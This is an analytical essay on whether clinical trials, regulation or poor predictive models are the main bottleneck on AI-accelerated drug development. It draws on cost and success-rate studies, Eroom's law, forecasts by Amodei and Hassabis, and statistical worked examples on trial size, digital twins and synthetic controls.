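# Are clinical trials and regulation the real bottleneck on AI-accelerated medicine?

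## How long drug development takes, what it costs and whether it is getting worse

Drug development turns an idea about a disease into a medicine that doctors can prescribe. It starts in a laboratory, moves to animals and then to people, and ends when a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), accepts the evidence that the drug is safe and works. The process usually takes more than ten years, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human testing never reach the market.

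Artificial intelligence has made the early part of drug development faster and cheaper. Software can suggest which protein a drug should act on and design molecules that do so, which has revived an old argument about what holds new medicines back. Optimists about AI blame the quality of drug candidates, which they expect to improve quickly. Jack Scannell, a former investment analyst who now runs a biotechnology company, mainly blames laboratory and animal models that predict human results badly. Some economists, and writers in the progress-studies movement (which looks for ways to speed up scientific and economic progress), blame the time, expense and rules of clinical trials.

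All of them use "bottleneck" to mean the step whose improvement would most increase the number or speed of new medicines. But a step can hold medicines back by taking the most time, costing the most money or causing the most failures, and in drug development these are different steps.

### From target to approval

Most drug projects now begin with a target, a molecule in the body (usually a protein) that seems to drive the disease. In a presentation, Eli Lilly (2010) contrasted this with older practice, in which doctors saw that a substance such as aspirin worked and researchers found out why later. Newer targets often come from genetics. For example, studies of people with rare and extreme traits pointed to PCSK9, a protein that affects cholesterol.

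Researchers screen compounds for "hits" that act on the target, develop the best hits into "leads", and then adjust the leads until one is potent enough and has the other properties a drug needs. They run preclinical tests in cells and animals to check whether it is safe enough to give to people. Phase I establishes safety and dose in a small number of people, Phase II looks for the first evidence of benefit in patients, and Phase III tries to confirm that benefit in large trials. The company then submits its results to the regulator.

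The usual baseline for this path is a model that Paul and colleagues published in 2010, using data from 13 large companies and Eli Lilly's records. *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D* (Kimmitt and Vieira, 2020) lists the model's assumptions, which describe the industry of the 2000s. The table compares them with newer estimates from *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016), which followed 1,442 drugs that the 50 largest companies first tested in people between 1995 and 2007. Phases often overlap, so the months in the newer estimates run from the start of one phase to the start of the next.

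| Stage | Months, Paul and colleagues (historical baseline) | Share that pass, Paul and colleagues (historical baseline) | Months, DiMasi and colleagues | Share that pass, DiMasi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target to hit | 12 | 80% | – | – |
| Hit to lead | 18 | 75% | – | – |
| Lead optimization | 24 | 85% | – | – |
| Preclinical | 12 | 69% | – | – |
| Phase I | 18 | 54% | 19.8 | 59.5% |
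| Phase II | 30 | 34% | 30.3 | 35.5% |
| Phase III | 30 | 70% | 30.7 | 62.0% |
| Submission to approval or launch | 18 | 91% | 16.0 | 90.4% |

The baseline path takes 162 months, or thirteen and a half years, and 66 of those months come before the first human dose. If AI halved the time before human testing, it would save 33 months and leave 129, about 80% of the original total. If the early work took no time at all, eight years would still remain. This calculation assumes that the trials and the kind of drug entering them stay the same. Better candidates might also pass more often, but a timetable doesn't measure failure rates.

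Failures are distributed across the phases differently from time. Multiplying the baseline pass rates from Phase I onward gives an 11.7% probability of success. Of 100 drugs that enter Phase I, 46 drop out in that phase, about 36 in Phase II, five or six in Phase III and one at regulatory review. Phase II has by far the lowest pass rate, at 34%. Doubling it to 68% would double the number of launches per 100 entrants, from about 12 to 23, without shortening development. Most late failures occur because the drug does not work well enough. In a count of Phase II and III failures from 2013 to 2015 that Kimmitt and Vieira cite, lack of efficacy accounted for 52% and safety for 24%. This is why Scannell cares so much about predictive validity, or how closely early test results track the same drugs' effects in patients.

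Other estimates of the overall probability of success range widely, partly because researchers count differently. *Clinical development success rates for investigational drugs* (Hay et al., 2014) gives the example of an antibody tested against four cancers and approved for one. Its success rate is 100% if counted by drug but 25% if counted by disease. Wong, Siah and Lo (2019) reached 13.8% with a method that fills in missing records, for example by inferring that a drug in Phase III must have passed Phase II. Dowden and Munro (2019) put the figure at 7% for 2015 to 2017 in a group of about 30 companies. Success rates vary even more by disease than by method. Wong and colleagues found a rate of 3.4% for cancer drugs and roughly 33% for vaccines.

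The regulator's review takes up a modest share of development time. In the sample of DiMasi and colleagues, companies needed 80.8 months on average to get from the first human test to submission, and the review then took 16.0 months, so abolishing the review would shorten the time from first human test to approval by about a sixth. Reviews in the United States used to take longer. The average peaked at 37 months in 1984–85 and fell to 12.7 months in 1998–99, according to a study that Kimmitt and Vieira summarize. During that period, a 1992 law required companies to start paying fees toward the FDA's reviews. Review time doesn't capture all of the FDA's influence, because the agency also decides what evidence it will accept, which helps determine how long trials last.

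### What a new drug costs

Published estimates of the cost of one approved drug range from $161 million to $4.54 billion, according to *AI Versus Eroom's Law* in The Century of Biology, an investor's newsletter. Much of the spread comes from what economists choose to include. The study by DiMasi and colleagues illustrates this well because it shows each step.

A survey of ten companies covered 106 drugs. For drugs that entered each phase, trials cost an average of $25.3 million in Phase I, $58.6 million in Phase II and $255.4 million in Phase III. Only 59.5% of the drugs that entered Phase I reached Phase II, and 21.1% reached Phase III, so the expected cost of trials was $114.2 million per drug entering Phase I. Phase III made up almost half of this, even though most drugs never reached it. If the bottleneck is money, Phase III is the obvious candidate.

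Failed projects multiply the bill. Since only 11.83% of entrants win approval, each success has to carry the costs of more than seven failures as well as its own:

$114.2 million ÷ 0.1183 ≈ $965 million

Discovery and preclinical work add $430 million, bringing the total to $1,395 million in cash. The success rate was 21.5% in the same group's previous study. The decline since then accounts for a 1.8-fold rise in the cost of trials per approval, out of a total rise of 2.6-fold after inflation. Higher failure rates therefore contributed more to the increase than higher trial costs per drug.

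The full estimate also includes the cost of capital. Investors who fund a drug could have put their money elsewhere, so the economists add a return of 10.5% a year above inflation. At that rate, a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as $2.71. This raises the total to $2,558 million in 2013 dollars, 45% of which is the cost of capital. Work before human testing accounts for 31% of the cash spent but 43% of the full cost, because companies spend that money first and wait longest for a return on it. Faster discovery is therefore worth more to an investor than its share of the cash would suggest.

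The figure may be too high because the sample covers large companies and only the drugs they developed themselves. In most datasets, licensed drugs succeed more often, since someone has already screened out weaker candidates. The underlying data are also confidential, and the Tufts center where DiMasi works takes unrestricted grants from drug companies, though none of them paid for this study. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020), in *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market*, instead used public filings for 63 drugs that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018. They estimated a median cost of roughly $1 billion per drug, including failures and the cost of capital. This lower figure does not refute the higher one, because filings that break out spending by drug come mostly from smaller companies, and a median gives little weight to a few very expensive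 projects.

A 2024 report prepared for the US health department attributes only 7% of out-of-pocket spending to work before human testing and 68% to the three clinical phases. People who argue that discovery hardly matters are often thinking of a breakdown like this. In its discussion of the report, the newsletter The Century of Biology objects that small biotechnology companies usually sell a drug before Phase III, and that work before human testing makes up about 30% of their spending through Phase II.

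The newest figure comes from the consultancy Deloitte, which tracks the 20 largest drug companies. Its report *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* (2026) puts the average cost of taking a drug from discovery to launch, including failures, at $2,671 million in 2025, up from $2,229 million a year earlier. This is close to the DiMasi estimate but doesn't confirm it, because the methods differ. Deloitte's cost per drug rises whenever companies spend more or have fewer drugs in late development. Both happened in 2025, when 17 of the 20 companies raised their research budgets and the late-stage pipeline shrank by 4.6%. Colin Terry, a partner at Deloitte, said AI is so far probably one of the things pushing the cost up.

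### Eroom's law

In 2012 Scannell and colleagues named the long decline in drug research productivity "Eroom's law", spelling "Moore" backwards because the trend is the opposite of Moore's law, which describes the exponential improvement of computer chips. From 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years. That makes between six and seven halvings in sixty years, which matches the roughly hundredfold fall that Scannell reports in a later essay for the OECD. Over the same period, the tools of drug research improved enormously, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than the cost of computing.

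The 2012 paper gave four causes, which Scannell discussed again with Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*. The "better than the Beatles" problem is that a new drug has to beat all the cheap generics already available, much as a new band would struggle if every old record were free and nobody tired of them, so research moves on to harder diseases. The "cautious regulator" problem is that regulators tighten the rules after each drug scandal and seldom loosen them afterwards. This process goes back to 1962, when the United States toughened its drug law after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. The "throw money at it" tendency is the habit of responding to every difficulty with more staff and bigger budgets, which the industry could afford while its profits were high. The "basic research–brute force" bias is the tendency to overestimate how much molecular biology and the rapid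 screening of huge numbers of compounds will raise the odds of success in people.

Scannell still thinks these causes broadly explain the period up to 2010, with some changes. He would now rename the "cautious regulator" cause, because regulators reflect what the public expects of them, and he thinks the urge to throw money at problems has probably weakened since returns began to fall around 2000. The four causes are hard to weigh against one another, and the cost data do not set trials apart from earlier research. Work before human testing took about 30% of cash spending in both of the last two studies by DiMasi and colleagues, whose drugs reached the market around 1997 and 2008 on average, so the cost of this work per approved drug rose about as fast as the cost of trials.

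### Whether the decline has stopped

Eroom's law, as originally defined, stopped holding around 2010. Scannell told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars has "bumped around flat" since then. The Century of Biology cites him for the view that the law has steadily continued, but his own account is better evidence of what he thinks.

The number of drugs approved each year is more encouraging. Munos (2009) recorded 21 approvals in the United States in 2008, a number no higher than 50 years earlier, but about 50 drugs are now approved each year. If approvals have more than doubled while approvals per dollar of research spending have stayed flat, research spending must have more than doubled too.

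Ringel and colleagues (2020) argued in *Breaking Eroom's Law* that the turn was real. Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020) also treated 2010 as a turning point on *Journal Club*, a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Falling failure rates are one plausible reason. In one series that Kimmitt and Vieira report, the probability of success from Phase I to launch fell from 16.4% in the late 1990s to 7.5% in 2008–11, then rose to 11.6% in 2012–14. However, Dowden and Munro found that it rose only from 6% to 7% between 2010–12 and 2015–17.

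Companies have also changed what they develop. Drugs whose mechanism has support from human genetics are two to three times as likely to succeed, according to The Century of Biology, and biologics (drugs such as antibodies, made in living cells) succeed about twice as often as conventional small molecules. Large molecules like these now make up 55% of the late-stage pipeline that Deloitte tracks. Rare diseases account for 36% of it, but Dowden and Munro found almost the same late-stage success rate for rare and common diseases, 61% against 63%. If the move to rare diseases has helped, the reason is probably that their trials are smaller.

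DiMasi and colleagues found that the time from first making a compound to first testing it in people had fallen from 52.0 months in their previous study to 31.2, while the time from first human testing to submission for approval had grown by 8.7 months. Laboratory work was therefore speeding up well before the current generation of AI, but longer trials offset part of the gain. A separate study in Kimmitt and Vieira's review found that the median Phase III trial lengthened from 33 months in 2006 to about 40 by 2015.

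Deloitte forecasts the returns that the 20 largest companies will earn on their late-stage drugs, and its average rose from 1.2% in 2022 to 7.0% in 2025. Most of that recovery comes from GLP-1 drugs, the new treatments for obesity and diabetes. Without them and closely related drugs, the average return fell from 3.8% in 2024 to 2.9% in 2025. The median company's return, with GLP-1 drugs included, rose only from 3.8% to 4.0%. Even the 7.0% average is below the 10.5% that DiMasi and colleagues used as the industry's cost of capital for an earlier period, and Scannell also thinks that returns in recent years have probably not covered the cost of capital. A few very lucrative drugs can raise the average return a lot without making the next drug cheaper to develop or more likely to work.

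## The case that AI will shorten development

Some optimists expect AI to speed up trials as well as discovery by producing better drug candidates. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, gives one of the most detailed versions of this case. Amodei worked in biology and neuroscience before becoming chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. He calls his predictions guesses and acknowledges that most of the details may be wrong.

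### Amodei's argument

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It could work alone for days or weeks, direct laboratory equipment through a computer, and run as millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in the first 5 to 10 years after such a system exists. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he guessed that it was one to three years away.

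Amodei concedes in the essay that there is much intelligence can't do. Cells and animals develop at their own speed, and many experiments have to be done in sequence. Clear data are scarce in biology, and some systems are too complex to predict. Laws and habits also slow progress, including the legal requirements for clinical trials. He expects these limits to be severe at first and then ease as AI finds ways around them, for example by developing cell tests that replace animal experiments.

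Amodei expects a large speed-up because he thinks a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The same few researchers often make several such discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of these discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used for general gene editing. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, many AI "virtual biologists" could pursue them at once. He therefore guesses that AI could make such discoveries ten times as often. He doubts that it could deliver a century of progress in a year, because some experiments would still have to wait for others.

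This evidence is suggestive at best, because researchers who make several big discoveries also tend to have the best-funded laboratories, and missed opportunities are easier to spot in hindsight. Discoveries also take time to become medicines. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could program CRISPR to cut chosen stretches of DNA, and regulators first approved a medicine based on it in late 2023. The eight years of trials and review in the historical baseline would take up most of Amodei's 5 to 10 years, so his forecast depends on faster trials as well as faster discovery.

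Amodei agrees with critics that bureaucracy delays trials, but he attributes much of the delay to the drugs' modest benefits. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it does more good than harm. Drugs that work very well move faster. Regulators cleared the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks about two months would have been enough. He considers "~1 year end-to-end for a drug" compatible with his forecast, as long as many drugs are developed at the same time and each needs only a few attempts. Better cell and animal models, or simulations, might further reduce the number of attempts.

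Amodei was less specific in 2026. In an interview with Patel, he said only that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Ruxandra Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) credits him with predicting one-year trials in that interview, but Patel had asked him to suppose that trials took a year. Later in the interview, Amodei worried that AI would find drugs so quickly that the approval pipeline "will get jammed up", and he called for lighter rules for drugs whose safety and benefit are obvious. This brings him closer to those who blame trials and regulation, since a jammed pipeline would make testing the bottleneck even if every candidate were excellent.

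### Hassabis and Isomorphic Labs

Demis Hassabis runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. He made a bolder claim in April 2025, when he told CBS News that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. He said that designing a drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might reduce the years to months or even weeks. In September 2025, in Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months*, he said he would like to see this happen "in the next couple of years".

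His main reason is that computer simulation can replace much of the trial and error in the laboratory. He told Fortune (2026) that this could make drug discovery "1,000 times more efficient". But his argument is about discovery, while ten years and billions of dollars is roughly what the whole path to approval takes, including trials. Even if the work before human testing went a thousand times faster, those eight years of trials and review would remain, and development as a whole would be only about 1.7 times as fast. Ending disease within a decade would also require much shorter trials, or drugs that fail far less often.

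Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs within Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2021 to put these ideas into practice. Its software predicts how a potential drug will sit against its target protein and how tightly it will bind, so that chemists can choose which compounds to make. *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarizes a technical report the company published in February 2026. On the structures least like its training data, the software placed small molecules correctly about half the time, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3, the latest version of AlphaFold. These are the company's own results. They show progress in chemistry, but a drug that binds perfectly to a protein will still fail if the protein doesn't matter much in the disease.

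Isomorphic has yet to announce a human trial, although other companies already have AI-discovered drugs in trials. Hassabis first said the company would have drugs in clinical trials by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*. By May he was saying that he "misspoke" about the earlier date and had meant preclinical tests (Quartz, 2026). On November 17, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and "positive preclinical results" in cancer and immune disease, and said it was moving its first programs "towards clinical trials". It didn't publish the data, name its first candidate or say when it would give a drug to people. The $5 billion round and Isomorphic's $2.1 billion round in May were the two largest biotech financings of the year, according to Jensen (2026)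 in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*.

If Isomorphic's first trial starts around the end of 2026, the company will have taken more than five years to reach it, about as long as the historical baseline. That comparison is a little unfair, because Isomorphic spent part of the time building its software and is working on several drugs at once. The time its later drugs take to reach trials will be a better test.

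### Whether stronger drugs make trials faster

Amodei's link between better drugs and faster trials has a sound statistical basis. Suppose a trial compares the average outcome of patients on a drug with that of patients on a control treatment. The number of patients it needs depends mostly on *d*, the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients vary. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Under these conditions, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for the false-alarm limit plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). With n patients in each arm, the standard error is √(2/n) standard deviations, which gives:

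n per arm ≈ 2 × 2.8² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

A trial of a drug with an effect of 0.3 standard deviations needs about 175 patients per arm. Doubling the effect cuts that number by a factor of four, to about 44. If the cost per patient stays the same, most of the trial's cost disappears too.

A stronger drug reduces the length of a trial less steeply than the number of patients it needs. If the trial enrolls 20 patients a month and follows each of them for a year, the weaker drug needs 350 patients and 29.5 months, 17.5 of them for enrollment. The stronger drug needs 88 patients and 16.4 months. The year of follow-up is the same in both trials, and it makes up almost three-quarters of the shorter one.

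A stronger drug can also shorten the follow-up in some trials. Many cancer trials end when a set number of patients have died, and that number depends on how much the drug lowers the death rate. With equal arms and the same error limits as before, a drug that cuts the death rate by a fifth needs about 631 deaths, but one that halves it needs only 66. Amodei's argument is strongest here, because a trial can show that an excellent drug works long before most patients have died.

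The COVID-19 vaccines are a good example of fast development, but they had unusual advantages. Pfizer and BioNTech's main trial needed only 170 infections to reach its result because the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases. The companies still enrolled about 43,000 people because few participants would catch the virus in any given month. The speed therefore came partly from running a very large, expensive trial during an epidemic. An equally effective drug for a slow, uncommon disease could still take years to test.

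Safety also limits how small a trial can be. With 44 people on the drug, there is about a 5% chance of missing a side effect that affects one person in 15. For the same confidence with a side effect that affects one person in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 people on the drug. Rare harms are just as hard to find when the drug's benefit is large, although a large benefit can justify more risk.

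The problem of follow-up most directly affects Amodei's boldest prediction, a doubling of the human lifespan, because proving that a drug adds decades of life would take decades. He acknowledges this and says the most important need may be reliable biological markers of aging. His prediction therefore depends on regulators and doctors trusting such markers as a surrogate endpoint.

### AI inside the trial

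Davis Plüss (2026) reported in *AI's next pharma challenge* that drug companies are also betting that AI can fix the testing process itself. For example, software can compare health records with a trial's entry criteria to flag people who might qualify, and use past enrollment to predict which hospitals will recruit quickly. In the imaginary trial above, doubling the enrollment rate would save almost nine months. It would save much less in a trial that already recruits quickly or has to follow patients for five years.

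Digital twins reduce the number of patients a trial needs. A model trained on patients from earlier trials forecasts how each new participant would fare on the control treatment, using only measurements from before treatment starts. Researchers still assign participants to the drug or the control at random. In the analysis, they subtract the part of each patient's outcome that the forecast explains. This leaves less random variation, so they need fewer patients to detect the drug's effect.

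How much smaller the trial can be depends on r, the correlation between forecast and outcome. Adjusting for the forecast reduces the variance to 1 − r² of its original value, and the number of patients needed falls in proportion. A correlation of 0.5 means the trial needs 25% fewer patients, compared with 9% fewer at 0.3 and 49% fewer at 0.7. The table shows how this would change the imaginary trial, alone and combined with the other improvements.

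| Change to the trial | Patients | Months to enroll | Months of follow-up | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 350 | 17.5 | 12 | 29.5 |
| Digital twins with a correlation of 0.5 | 262 | 13.1 | 12 | 25.1 |
| Enrollment twice as fast | 350 | 8.8 | 12 | 20.8 |
| Drug effect twice as large | 88 | 4.4 | 12 | 16.4 |
| All three | 66 | 1.7 | 12 | 13.7 |

In practice, digital twins will often save less than 25%, because many trials already adjust for simple measurements such as a patient's score at the start. If that score alone has a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome, and adding the AI forecast raises the combined correlation to 0.5, the forecast saves only about 11% more. But the method carries little risk, because a poor forecast wastes the effort of making it but doesn't bias the comparison, which random assignment still protects.

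Regulators are fairly comfortable with this approach for that reason. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency endorsed a version of it for Phase II and III trials that measure outcomes on a continuous scale. FDA guidance from 2023 also lets companies adjust for baseline characteristics that predict the outcome.

Synthetic controls could reduce enrollment by more. If records of past patients replaced the whole control group, the imaginary trial would need 175 people instead of 350. This is especially attractive for rare diseases, where patients are hard to find, and for fatal ones, where few people want to risk getting the control treatment. But past patients may have been sicker, received worse care or had their symptoms measured differently. Researchers can adjust only for differences that they know about and have recorded.

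Even a modest mismatch between past and current patients can make a useless drug appear to work. Suppose a drug does nothing, but the past patients did 0.2 standard deviations worse than today's patients would have done without it. With 175 patients in each group, the drug would appear to work in about 46% of trials, compared with 2.5% of properly randomized trials, where only chance could produce that result. Adding patients makes the problem worse, because the trial then measures the wrong difference more precisely. With 1,000 in each group, the drug would appear to work about 99% of the time.

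International guidelines that the FDA and European regulators have adopted therefore generally restrict fully external control groups to cases where the drug's effect is dramatic and the usual course of the disease is highly predictable. This fits Amodei's argument well, because if AI produced drugs with very large effects, a bias of 0.2 standard deviations would matter less and regulators could accept synthetic controls more often. But most drugs in today's pipeline have modest effects, and the method is riskiest for these drugs, for which the savings would also be most welcome.

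Companies also use AI simulations to predict whether a trial will succeed before anyone runs it. In October 2026, Reuters described several of these companies in a story that KSL published as *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. Some of the simulations take a month or less. Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of QuantHealth, one of the companies, said the aim should be "to run fewer trials that are going to fail". That would ease the bottleneck caused by failed trials, even if each remaining trial took as long as before.

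BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, forecasts trial results by simulating patients who match a trial's entry criteria and modeling the drug's effect on them. In July 2026 it gave Reuters forecasts for several prominent trials before their results were known. By October it had been right about five of six. It correctly predicted success for a melanoma vaccine from Moderna and Merck and for a pneumococcal vaccine from Vaxcyte. It also predicted poor results for three drugs, including del-desiran, a Novartis treatment for a rare muscular dystrophy.

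Reuters had the forecasts in advance, so the company couldn't adjust them afterwards, which makes this record better evidence than most vendors' claims. The del-desiran forecast is also impressive because it went against expectations. Novartis's chief executive had predicted peak sales of $5 billion a year, and Novartis shares fell 11% when the trial failed.

Six forecasts are far too few to establish how accurate the system is. Coin flips would produce at least five correct forecasts out of six about one time in nine, and the result is compatible with a true accuracy from about 36% to almost 100%. Some outcomes may also have been easy to guess. Since roughly 60% of drugs pass Phase III, someone who predicted success every time would be right about 60% of the time. It would take about 40 forecasts to reliably distinguish a system that is right 80% of the time from one that always predicts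 success.

Alex Devereson, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, says drug companies are still only "dipping their toes" into trial modeling. Investment in AI drug discovery more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, to $8.4 billion, but McKinsey found that most of the attention was on tasks such as molecule design, where AI works best today, and less on proving that drugs work. Around the start of October 2026, US health regulators announced measures to speed up trials, and a federal health official told Reuters that the measures could help create a path for using predictive AI in clinical development.

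A simulator could also lead a company to drop good drugs. Suppose its predictions are right five times out of six, both for drugs that would pass Phase III and for drugs that would fail. If a company used it to screen 100 candidates, 62 of which would pass, the company would drop about 32 of the 38 failures, and the success rate of the remaining trials would rise from 62% to 89%. But it would also drop about ten drugs that work. The number of new medicines would rise only if the company used the savings to find and test more than enough good candidates to replace them.

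## The case that the main obstacle is predicting what works in people

A trial simulator is one of many tests that companies use to decide which drug candidates to drop. Scannell thinks the accuracy of these tests matters more than almost anything else in drug research. If he is right, AI that designs molecules faster will mostly give companies more candidates that fail, unless it also helps them predict which ones will work in people.

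### Why a better test can beat a bigger search

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) treats drug research as a chain of decisions. A company starts with a huge number of possible drugs, very few of which would work. At each stage, it tests the remaining candidates and keeps those that score above a threshold. If a test keeps 60% of the good candidates but only 6% of the bad ones, the ratio of good to bad improves tenfold. A second test can multiply that gain, but only if it catches bad candidates that the first one missed.

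Here, a test's predictive validity is the correlation between drug candidates' scores on the test and their usefulness in patients. A correlation of 0 means the scores carry no information, and 1 means they rank the candidates perfectly.

Suppose a company tests N candidates and takes the top scorer into trials. Scores and true quality both follow a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average. With a correlation of ρ, a candidate that scores y has an expected quality of only ρ × y, because luck accounts for part of any high score. This gives:

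expected quality of the chosen candidate = ρ × expected highest of N scores

The highest score among 1,000 candidates is on average 3.241 standard deviations above the mean. Among 100,000 candidates it is 4.384, so a search a hundred times larger increases that distance by only about a third.

| Correlation with results in patients | Expected quality, 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 100,000 candidates |
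|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.32 |
| 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.19 |

A test with a correlation of 0.4 therefore does about as well with 1,000 candidates as one with a correlation of 0.3 does with 100,000. In both cases, the chosen candidate has about a one-in-seven chance of being in the true top 1%.

Scannell and Bosley's fuller model gives similar results. Raising the correlation by 0.1 often increases the share of chosen candidates that are good more than testing ten times as many candidates does, and sometimes more than testing a hundred times as many. When the test is poor, testing more candidates barely helps. Adding more tests also helps little. In one of their examples, finding each good candidate takes 14 candidates with a single test that has a correlation of 0.9, but 70 with three tests in a row that have correlations of 0.6.

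These results apply when fewer than about 10% of candidates are good, so they describe laboratory research better than clinical trials. Scannell and Bosley often got similar results with distributions other than the bell curve. They also assumed a fixed pool of candidates and did not address how to start with a better one. AI software that designs molecules can improve the pool as well as search it faster.

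A more serious weakness is that researchers can rarely measure predictive validity. Companies test in people only the drug candidates that passed earlier tests, so they never find out how the rejected ones would have done. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) compares predictive validity to dark matter, which has a strong basis in theory but is very hard to observe directly.

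The historical evidence is therefore indirect. In the 1930s, researchers looked for antibacterial drugs by testing a few hundred compounds in living animals. Scannell and colleagues say this worked better than companies' screens around 2000, which tested about ten million compounds against single bacterial targets. The early researchers may have done better partly because the easiest drugs had not yet been found. Hepatitis C is a cleaner example. Companies could hardly develop drugs that attack the virus directly until scientists made "replicons", pieces of viral genetic material that copy themselves in cultured cells. Companies could then test and improve compounds reliably, and the resulting drugs transformed treatment.

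For decades, cancer researchers chose drugs by testing them on fast-growing cancer cells. The drugs they chose worked well against fast-growing cancers such as childhood leukemia, but did much less against most others.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that much of Eroom's law, the long decline in drug research productivity, could be explained by good disease models falling out of use while bad ones remain. Good models lead to good drugs, which become cheap generics and leave little reason to keep working on the same disease. Models of stomach acid, for example, produced excellent ulcer drugs and then lost most of their commercial value. Bad models stay in use because their diseases remain untreated. This explanation is plausible, but nobody can check how much of the decline it accounts for without a record of models' predictive validity over time.

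There is better evidence that good early tests can reduce a particular cause of failure. Poor absorption and related problems caused about 40% of failures in 1991 but only about 10% by 2000, after companies started testing for them early, according to *Sources & Evidence* in Deep Phenotype, a publication of the drug company insitro. Failures from lack of efficacy did not fall over that period. AstraZeneca later required stronger evidence that each drug acted on the right target, reached the right tissue in sufficient amounts and was being tested in the right patients. The share of its candidates that completed Phase III successfully rose from 4% in 2005–10 to 19% in 2012–16. But the company changed several things at once, so better prediction may not explain the whole increase.

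### Why companies underinvest in better models

Scannell and colleagues think companies spend too little on better disease models because their rivals share the benefit. A company can patent a molecule and stop others from selling it. But if it builds a model that proves a target matters, competitors can learn this from its trial results or by hiring its staff, then design their own molecules. Gilead made a great deal of money from its hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir, while most of the value of replicons, the cell-based model used to test hepatitis C drugs, went to companies that hadn't invented them.

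Market valuations fit this explanation. In March 2022, the ten largest contract research companies, which sell testing services, were together worth about 7.5% as much as the ten largest drug companies. This is only weak evidence, since contract researchers do a lot of routine work that would earn modest profits anyway.

Companies also neglect cheap ways to check the models they already have. Scannell and colleagues estimate that an expert would need several weeks to set criteria for judging animal models of Alzheimer's disease, then a week or two to assess each model. This would cost very little compared with a Phase II trial, which costs $58.6 million on average. Yet in a review of 28 briefing documents for researchers running Phase I trials, fewer than a third gave any reason for the choice of animal model.

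One solution is for companies working on the same disease to pay for better models together. Another is to pick diseases where good evidence already exists. Drug Target Review cites Vertex and Regeneron as companies that favor diseases with strong human genetic evidence. But everyone can see the same evidence, so companies crowd around the same targets. By 2024, 37 targets accounted for about a quarter of all the drug–target pairs in development. The number of new targets entering the pipeline had fallen to about 30 a year from around 100 before the pandemic, even though the pipeline had nearly doubled since 2015.

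### Why designing molecules is not enough

In August 2026, Andreas Bender, Scannell and several colleagues applied this argument to AI in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*. They called AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited", as Primack and Rychlewski reported in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (2026). Shaywitz, a co-author, explains in *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that they modeled equal improvements in speed, cost and success at different stages and found that better success around Phase II helped most.

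The cost data from DiMasi and colleagues also support this conclusion. The table shows how their figures change if one factor improves by a fifth and everything else stays the same.

| What improves by a fifth | Approvals per 100 drugs entering Phase I | Change in cash cost per approval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.8 | – |
| Cost of discovery and preclinical work | 11.8 | −6% |
| Cost of all trials | 11.8 | −14% |
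| Number of failures in Phase I | 13.4 | −6% |
| Number of failures in Phase II | 16.1 | −18% |
| Number of failures in Phase III | 13.3 | −11% |

Reducing Phase II failures has the largest effect because so many drugs fail at that stage. But the calculation assumes that every one-fifth improvement is equally hard to achieve. AI may cut the cost of laboratory work by far more than a fifth long before anyone knows how to prevent a fifth of Phase II failures. The table also leaves out time, which matters to patients and investors.

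Bender and colleagues say most AI work has gone into the early stages because that is where the data are. Public databases list more than a million molecules known to act on biological targets, but only a few thousand drugs have reached the market. A molecule that binds its target must also reach the right tissue in sufficient amounts, avoid acting on other proteins, be safe and treat the disease.

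They also distinguish between testing an AI model and testing whether it improves drug research. Two models can have the same overall accuracy, but one may be better at picking out the few best compounds and the other at rejecting toxic ones. Which is more useful depends on the decision scientists have to make. A model that doesn't change which compounds advance or which projects end won't produce more medicines, however accurate it is.

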